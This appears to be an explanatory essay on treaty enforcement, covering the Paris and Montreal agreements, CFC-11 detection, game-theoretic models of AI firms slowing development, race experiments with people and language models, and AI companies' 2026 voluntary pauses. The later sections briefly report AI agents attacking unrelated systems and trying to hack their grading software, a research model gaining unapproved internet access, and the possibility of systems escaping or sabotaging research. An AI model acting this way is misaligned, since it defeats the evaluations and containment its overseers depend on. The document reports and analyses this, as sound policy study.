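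The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated limits with targets that each government sets for itself. Governments must report on their progress and submit a new target every five years, but they face no penalty for missing one. These terms made it easy for countries to join, and by 2025 the agreement had 195 parties, including the European Union. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Nordhaus argued in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that Kyoto and Paris are both flawed because voluntary arrangements encourage countries to free-ride, or benefit from other countries' cuts without making their own.

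Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, 35 billion in 2015 and 38 billion in 2025. Growth has slowed since the 2015 Paris Agreement, and United Nations projections of this century's warming under current policies have fallen from more than 3 degrees Celsius to about 2.8. The agreement may explain some of that improvement, but the price of solar panels and batteries also fell steeply, which gave countries a selfish reason to switch from fossil fuels. Cheap substitutes may therefore be helping to limit emissions, though less than they helped to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

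### A climate club, and Europe's border charge

Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from countries outside the group. The tariff would be meant to make membership worthwhile, and its rate would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making each product.

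He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. These are its annual net gains in billions of dollars:

| | The United States joins | The United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| 4 per cent tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions if it joined and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. If it stayed out, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly thanks to other countries' cuts. The tariff would cost it $15.6 billion if it stayed out and earn it $36.7 billion if it joined, because it could tax imports from countries that stayed out.

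In the full model, no region joins without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50 the tariff has to be about 5 per cent, and at $100 some regions stay out even at 10 per cent, because cutting emissions costs them more than the tariff does. If every region joined, a $50 price would reduce emissions by 36 per cent, so bringing them close to zero would still require better technology.

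The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. The American example leaves some room for error. Even if the United States earned nothing from its own tariffs, joining would cost it $1.2 billion, compared with $8.6 billion for staying out. It would do better outside only if retaliation turned its trade gains as a member into a loss of more than $7.4 billion, but a real trade war could easily cost that much. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit these tariffs and prohibit retaliation, which would require the agreement of many of the countries he hoped to pressure.

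The closest real example is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began applying charges to imports in January 2026. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, at a price that follows the EU carbon market. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027. The EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws free permits from its own factories. For 2026, an importer whose supplier matches the EU's emissions benchmark pays for only 2.5 per cent of the supplier's emissions from making the goods, and the full charge will not apply until 2034.

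Importers can deduct from the EU's carbon charge any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. This gives foreign governments a reason to set their own price, because they then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, partly in anticipation of the charge.

The border charge is still much weaker than Nordhaus's club. It falls on a few products instead of a country's whole trade, and he had concluded that such carbon duties do little to make countries join. He noted that American power stations emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. The EU designed its charge mainly to stop leakage, so if few countries adopt carbon prices in response, that will be weak evidence about whether a uniform tariff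 would work.

Barrett doubts that governments would carry out very severe trade threats, or that the threatened countries would accept them as legitimate. He prefers separate treaties for particular gases and industries, each with enforcement suited to it. In 2009 he recommended one for hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took that approach in 2016, when they added these gases to the Montreal Protocol and its trade rules.

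### Do states need threats or help?

Many international lawyers think this emphasis on punishment is mistaken. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules because reconsidering every decision takes effort, and most people feel they ought to obey the law. When a state falls short, it is usually because the treaty was ambiguous, the government lacked the capacity to carry it out, or the social and economic changes it required took time. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, openness, and technical and financial help. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, and they offer it as a useful assumption.

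In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

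Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by abandoning the agreement. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

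Compliance alone gives a misleading picture of the Kyoto Protocol's success. The countries that stayed in for the first period all met their emissions limits, some by buying permits or credits. Global emissions dipped during the financial crisis in 2009 but soon rebounded, and they ended the period well above where they began.

Montreal is harder to interpret. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow too, noting that most of the early CFC cuts came before ratification and citing research that governments had been ready to make them voluntarily. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared estimates of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded the opposite. Rich countries may well have made the early cuts anyway, but it is much less likely that countries planning to expand production, as India was, would have given up CFCs without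 the treaty. Because Montreal both offered these countries money and threatened their trade, its success does not show which mattered more.

### The return of a banned gas

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected emissions to fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since 2012, probably because somebody was making CFC-11 again, though no government had reported any new production.

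Scientists detected the CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air at remote stations around the world. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have released 70,000. These numbers are close to the real ones. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) put average emissions at about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–12 and 69,000 in 2014–18. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia.

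To locate the source more precisely, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from closer stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where pollution from the mainland arrives in distinct plumes. They traced the plumes to their origins using weather data and computer models. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas.

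China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, slightly below their level before the rise. A second study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021), used the Korean and Japanese stations to examine the region itself. According to Montzka and colleagues, eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global fall, give or take 30 points.

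Chinese inspectors found much less illegal CFC-11 production than the measurements implied, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the global increase. The new foam contains between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades. However, Montzka and colleagues expect little damage to the ozone layer if emissions stay down.

This episode gives some support to Chayes and Chayes. The evidence suggests that companies broke the rules and the state failed to stop them. China acted after public exposure, without trade sanctions. But China had few reasons to resist, because other foam-making chemicals were available and its government gained little from the illegal factories. Exposure alone might achieve much less against a state that was cheating deliberately in an industry it considered vital.

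### What it takes to measure the total

The air stations allowed scientists to check global compliance without knowing who the producers were. This worked because CFC-11 has no natural source, spreads through the entire atmosphere and remains there for decades, and scientists know roughly how fast it breaks down. Even if a factory hid its accounts, the gas that leaked from its products would still reach the air over Hawaii. The offenders also had no control over the stations.

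Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report production and license imports and exports, as WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. When governments reported zero production but atmospheric measurements showed otherwise, scientists knew that somebody was cheating. These rules are a form of facility monitoring because they apply to chemical plants and traders, so officials don't have to watch people using refrigerators.

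A court still cannot tell from a total which factory to fine, so a reading at Mauna Loa does not by itself raise any single factory's chance of detection in the earlier formula for deterrence. Governments can learn from the reading that they need to look and, with stations nearby, which provinces to search, but inspectors have to find the factories. Measurement is also slow. The first report of the rise came five or six years after it began, a delay that was tolerable only because ozone damage builds up gradually.

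Scientists have measured the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since the late 1950s, and nobody doubts that it is rising. Good measurements were not enough, however, because the Kyoto Protocol gave countries no reason to act on them.

### Could a similar treaty work for AI?

The small number of producers is an advantage. Barrett suggested aluminium as a good candidate for a treaty like Montreal because ten companies made more than half the world's supply, using two smelting technologies. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, and most of its leading developers are in the United States or China. In the ten-country example, treaties held together with two or three members, which was too few to do much for the climate but might be enough to cover most frontier AI. However, the example leaves out rivalry. A country that limits its AI development may fear that a rival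 will gain a decisive military advantage by continuing, which is not usually a concern for a country that cuts its emissions.

Members of an AI treaty could also copy Montreal's trade rules by refusing to sell advanced chips to non-members. The threat would be believable, since governments that had limited their own developers would not want to equip a competitor. It would have less effect on a country able to make its own chips. For countries with no frontier developers, access to members' best models could be an incentive to join, as the Multilateral Fund was under Montreal.

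CFC manufacturers could give up the harmful chemical and go on selling refrigerants, and AI developers have similar substitutes for some dangerous practices. A developer can test a model more thoroughly before release, or remove instructions for making weapons from its training data, and still sell a very similar product. Where that is possible, a shared rule costs each company little, and companies that sell safety tools would gain customers from it. But when the danger comes from the capability itself, as it might with an AI able to do the work of its own designers, developers can make the product safer only by removing some of what their customers want.

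The greatest difficulty is that nobody can calculate how much danger the world's AI developers added last year, as scientists can calculate emissions of a gas by sampling the air somewhere remote. Capability tests measure only part of how dangerous a model is, and they miss any model that a company keeps to itself. Counts of accidents and crimes involving AI could give a rough total for common harms such as fraud, but they don't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

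Governments could instead add up the computing power in use, but they would have to collect the figures site by site, so the total would omit any data centre that nobody had found. It therefore could not reveal hidden sites in the way that the CFC-11 total revealed hidden factories.

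## A model of two AI developers choosing whether to slow down

The hundred developers in the earlier example each chose once, and none could react to the others. Real AI companies choose again with every model, and they can speed up or slow down when a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them to. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

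### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm's capability grows at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

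If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). The firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The numbers below are illustrative, and time is in years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | 0.5 |
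| α | Growth in a firm's profit per unit of its own capability | 0.3 |
| β | Fall in its profit per unit of its rival's capability | 0.2 |
| *r* | Discount rate, or how much less a firm values profit a year later | 0.15 |
| λ | Hazard, or yearly rate of disaster once the leader is past the threshold | 0.02 or 0.10 |

A hazard of 0.10 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year. In the general model, the hazard can rise as the leader moves further past the threshold, but the arithmetic is simplest when the hazard is constant.

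### What slowing down is worth to both firms

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* alongside safety, so each firm's profit grows by *g*(α − β), or 5 per cent a year, with no danger. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at 5 per cent and is discounted at 15 per cent is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10,

or ten times the firm's current annual profit.

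If both race at full speed, profit grows by α − β, or 10 per cent a year, but a disaster may end it. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

At a hazard of 0.02 this comes to 14.3, and at 0.10 it comes to 6.7. Both firms get a higher payoff from pacing when λ, the yearly danger that pacing removes, is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the yearly growth lost to pacing, which is 0.05 here.

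This comparison of joint payoffs shows which course two firms would choose if they could sign a binding contract, but it does not show that they will slow down without one. It also includes only their profits. At a hazard of 0.02 the firms prefer to race, although racing leads to disaster after fifty years on average, with a one-in-three chance of disaster within twenty. The public would lose much more in a disaster than the two firms' profits, so it might want them to pace at a far lower hazard. Liability could in principle make firms count some of those losses.

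### When each firm will slow down

To predict behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own plan. They concentrate on two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing plan, level firms advance with the safety threshold, a firm that has fallen behind catches up at full speed, and a firm that is ahead decides whether to wait for it. The outcome depends on the hazard:

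| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

Pacing cannot last when the hazard is below 0.05, the level at which racing and pacing give the two firms equal joint payoffs. A firm that races from the threshold sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger whether or not its rival also races, and the rival cannot get ahead. The firm is therefore guaranteed at least the value of joint racing, which is higher than the value of pacing.

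Pacing becomes possible once the hazard exceeds 0.05, but racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α, or 0.15. The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down gives up the same amount of growth whatever its rival does, but is spared some of the damage from its rival's growth only if the rival slows down too. The hazard therefore has to be higher before a leading firm will slow down against a rival that never does.

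At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off if both paced. Each will pace if it expects the other to, but will race if it expects the other to race. Some executives describe their situation this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." A firm that intended to race might say the same. But if such statements are sincere, the firms need assurance that others will pace more than they need punishment for racing. At a hazard of 0.02, assurance would not help, and a government that wanted the firms to slow down would have to change the payoff from racing.

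If the firms are already past the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard of 0.10, two level firms in the example would wait if they were less than about 1.6 units past the threshold, which means a pause of up to 3.2 years. If they were further past it, they would do better to keep racing. An agreement that firms would keep this year might therefore fail if they delayed it.

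Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing is worth 14.3 instead of 10, and the two cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. At a hazard of 0.10, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A government could speed up safety progress by funding safety research, without monitoring either firm. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance past the threshold.

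Even an agreement that suits both firms could expose everyone else to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions, which the example meets at a hazard of 0.10, two firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the threshold than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because it will get its own later.

### More firms, smaller losses and disagreement

The danger in this model depends only on the most advanced firm, so a second firm just behind the leader adds none. The model therefore describes a few powerful developers, Bostrom's Type-2a case, and is a poor guide to harms that build up from thousands of small contributions. Adding more frontier developers would also make pacing more fragile, since one firm that refused to slow down could create all the danger by itself.

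An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives some reason to think that larger groups can still stop. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends when development does. If two firms see each other's decisions immediately, development never goes beyond a point at which a lone remaining firm would choose to stop. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each can stop at that point knowing that the others will see it and stop in turn, until only one is left, which also prefers to stop. This requires every firm to see the others' decisions immediately and to know that the others are rational.

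The firms must also have a great deal to lose. In the model, both firms lose everything in a disaster, which is plausible if AI escapes human control but much less so if criminals use AI to attack hospitals. If a disaster destroyed only a tenth of each firm's value, a hazard of 0.10 would affect their decision about as much as a hazard of 0.01 does in the model, and they would race.

Both firms also have to agree on the hazard. Suppose the first believes it is 0.10 and the second believes it is 0.02. The second firm values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 10, so it races whatever its rival does. The first firm values joint racing at only 6.7, but it races too, because falling behind would not make the frontier safer. One firm's optimism is therefore enough to start a race that the other wants to avoid. Evidence that both firms accept about the danger could encourage restraint as much as a penalty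 would.

Greater danger generally produces more restraint, but it can also prolong the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that leaves a permanent background risk of disaster once someone has built it. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the risk. If the risk is higher by the same amount at every level of capability, the firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

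### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. An AI model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag of *L* years. Each firm paces as long as what it observes fits the agreement, and races permanently once it sees that the other firm has broken it.

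A firm that cheats can now race for *L* years before its rival responds. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both race from that point on. These are the values of cheating in the example at a hazard of 0.10, where honest pacing is worth 10:

| Lag before the rival sees | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 7.3 |
| 3 years | 8.5 |
| 5 years | 9.6 |
| 6 years | 10.1 |

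Pacing holds with a lag of up to about 5.75 years, but this limit falls quickly as the hazard falls. It is about 3.1 years at a hazard of 0.08 and only one year at 0.06. At a hazard of 0.15 or above, pacing can hold with any lag, because the danger alone is enough to deter cheating. These limits come from invented numbers and are not predictions about real companies, but they suggest that openness matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint.

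Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, could work inside companies and report on their progress. This would be a very narrow form of facility monitoring, covering a few companies' most advanced systems. The case for it may be stronger than the model implies, because the model treats a system as harmless until its developer deploys it. A system that could escape, or sabotage research inside the company, would be dangerous before deployment.

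Faster news of a stop does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In one example, a continuing race would bring disaster after one year on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, two rational firms can still both stop at once, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, a firm does better by stopping first. A modest gain in openness could therefore do harm when firms badly distrust each other, though a larger gain could undo that harm.

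An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), was more pessimistic about openness. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its ability minus the level of safety precautions it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the team with the highest score wins. A team with ability 0.9 that takes full precautions scores −0.1. A weaker team with ability 0.6 that takes half the precautions scores 0.1 and wins, and its AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing disaster. To beat it, the stronger team would have to cut its precautions below 0.8.

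Armstrong and his colleagues found that having more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information about where the teams stand can also increase it. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners, because the slightest advantage decides the race. Each team chooses only once, so none can make its caution depend on another's.

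*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) showed that the effect of public information on risk depends on how decisive a small lead is. In its model, luck also affects who wins. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. When a tiny lead guarantees victory, as in the older model, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition, and public information raises the risk. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, and public information often lowers the risk.

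These models also differ in what firms or states learn. A company may speed up if it learns that a rival is only a month behind, but it has a reason to keep to an agreed speed limit if it learns that the rival is doing so. An evaluator could in principle report only whether each company had stayed within the limit, without revealing how close any company is to its rivals.

### Could states choose a moratorium?

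Governments may want to win an AI race for military reasons that are not reflected in a company's profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could still lead two rival states to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt.

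In the model, each state either races, accepting a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. The cost of a disaster, *C*, is measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and racing against a state that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

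The wide middle range resembles the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can disappear when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. With *C* at 2, the leader pauses on its own, while the weaker state races because that is its best chance of catching up. If the two states had the same fears but were evenly matched, they could have agreed to stop.

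Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of disaster is rising, and cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government fears a disaster more than it wants to win. The model also favours a moratorium by assuming that pausing removes the danger entirely and that one of the states still goes on to build a safe superintelligence. If a pause might last indefinitely, or fail to make the technology safe, states would gain less from it. The model also assumes, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, that the two states choose only once and agree on how bad a disaster would be.

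### Race experiments with people and language models

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave, in which participants recruited online were paired as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

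A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the prize and could expect about 99 points.

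Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, also did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Analyses they had not planned showed a clearer pattern. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

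The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a larger lead was, if anything, associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe.

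The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness. Both the danger of a race and the threat that sustains pacing depend on this behavior. The experiment does not test whether a shared danger restrains people, because an Unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it. Participants also had no way to make an agreement.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. They compared how often each player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

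| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Behaviour varied widely from person to person, while most models kept to a narrow range. Humans and GPT-5.4-nano had similar averages but responded differently to their opponents. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

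A model can also play the game without reliably working out the consequences of its moves. Pham and colleagues gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of the questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those that required calculating expected payoffs.

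In small trials with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of competition. Changing the prompt to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, had a much larger effect, raising the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

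## The voluntary slowdown by AI companies in 2026

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI companies can talk to each other. In 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that the industry should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work, though only for weeks at a time and without a binding promise from any rival.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that capabilities could soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories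 included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

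He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he expected an extra year or two of work to reduce the danger greatly. He proposed three steps: each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

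Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also said development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. A Google researcher, commenting on the July statement, counted Hassabis among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

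On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they follow human intentions and values) during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

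None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text says that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

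### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It resumed this work after cutting frontier training off from the live internet.

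The second pause in training was still in force when OpenAI's president signed the accord. The company's commercial work continued, and at its developer conference the same day it unveiled products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, Basu notes, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

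Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

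Some of the other changes may last longer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also promised to trial a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

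These steps are smaller than the ones Amodei wants for the whole industry:

| | What Anthropic did or promised | What Amodei proposed for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Began working with them | Compulsory access for them |
| Waiting period before a new model assists research | 14 days, as an experiment | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Training | Postponed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | No training or release past set capability levels without matching safety improvements |

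A company that fears losing ground to its rivals has good reason to accept a stricter rule for everyone than it will follow alone. But a company could also propose such a rule without giving anything up if it expected governments to reject it, so the left-hand column is better evidence of what Anthropic will sacrifice.

### How much time the delay bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

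The model gives such a small number for a 42-day delay because research continues while the pretraining run waits. To illustrate with invented figures, not the project's, suppose researchers use the 42 days to find methods that shorten the eventual run by 20 days. The new AI model then arrives 22 days late. If having it would have made further research 10 per cent faster, the company loses a tenth of a day's progress for each of those 22 days, a total of 2.2 days.

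Lifland expects more from a waiting period, which would apply again to every new model and keep each one out of the research that produces its successor. His median estimates, which come from wide ranges, are:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

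The estimates for 14 days assume the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland himself calls generous.

Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. A company whose next model comes out six weeks late may lose customers even if the delay hardly affects frontier research. The delay could also be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all, because a model that is harder to steal is safer whenever it arrives. But nobody has yet shown how much the extra weeks improved security or alignment, and postponing the run did very little to slow the race.

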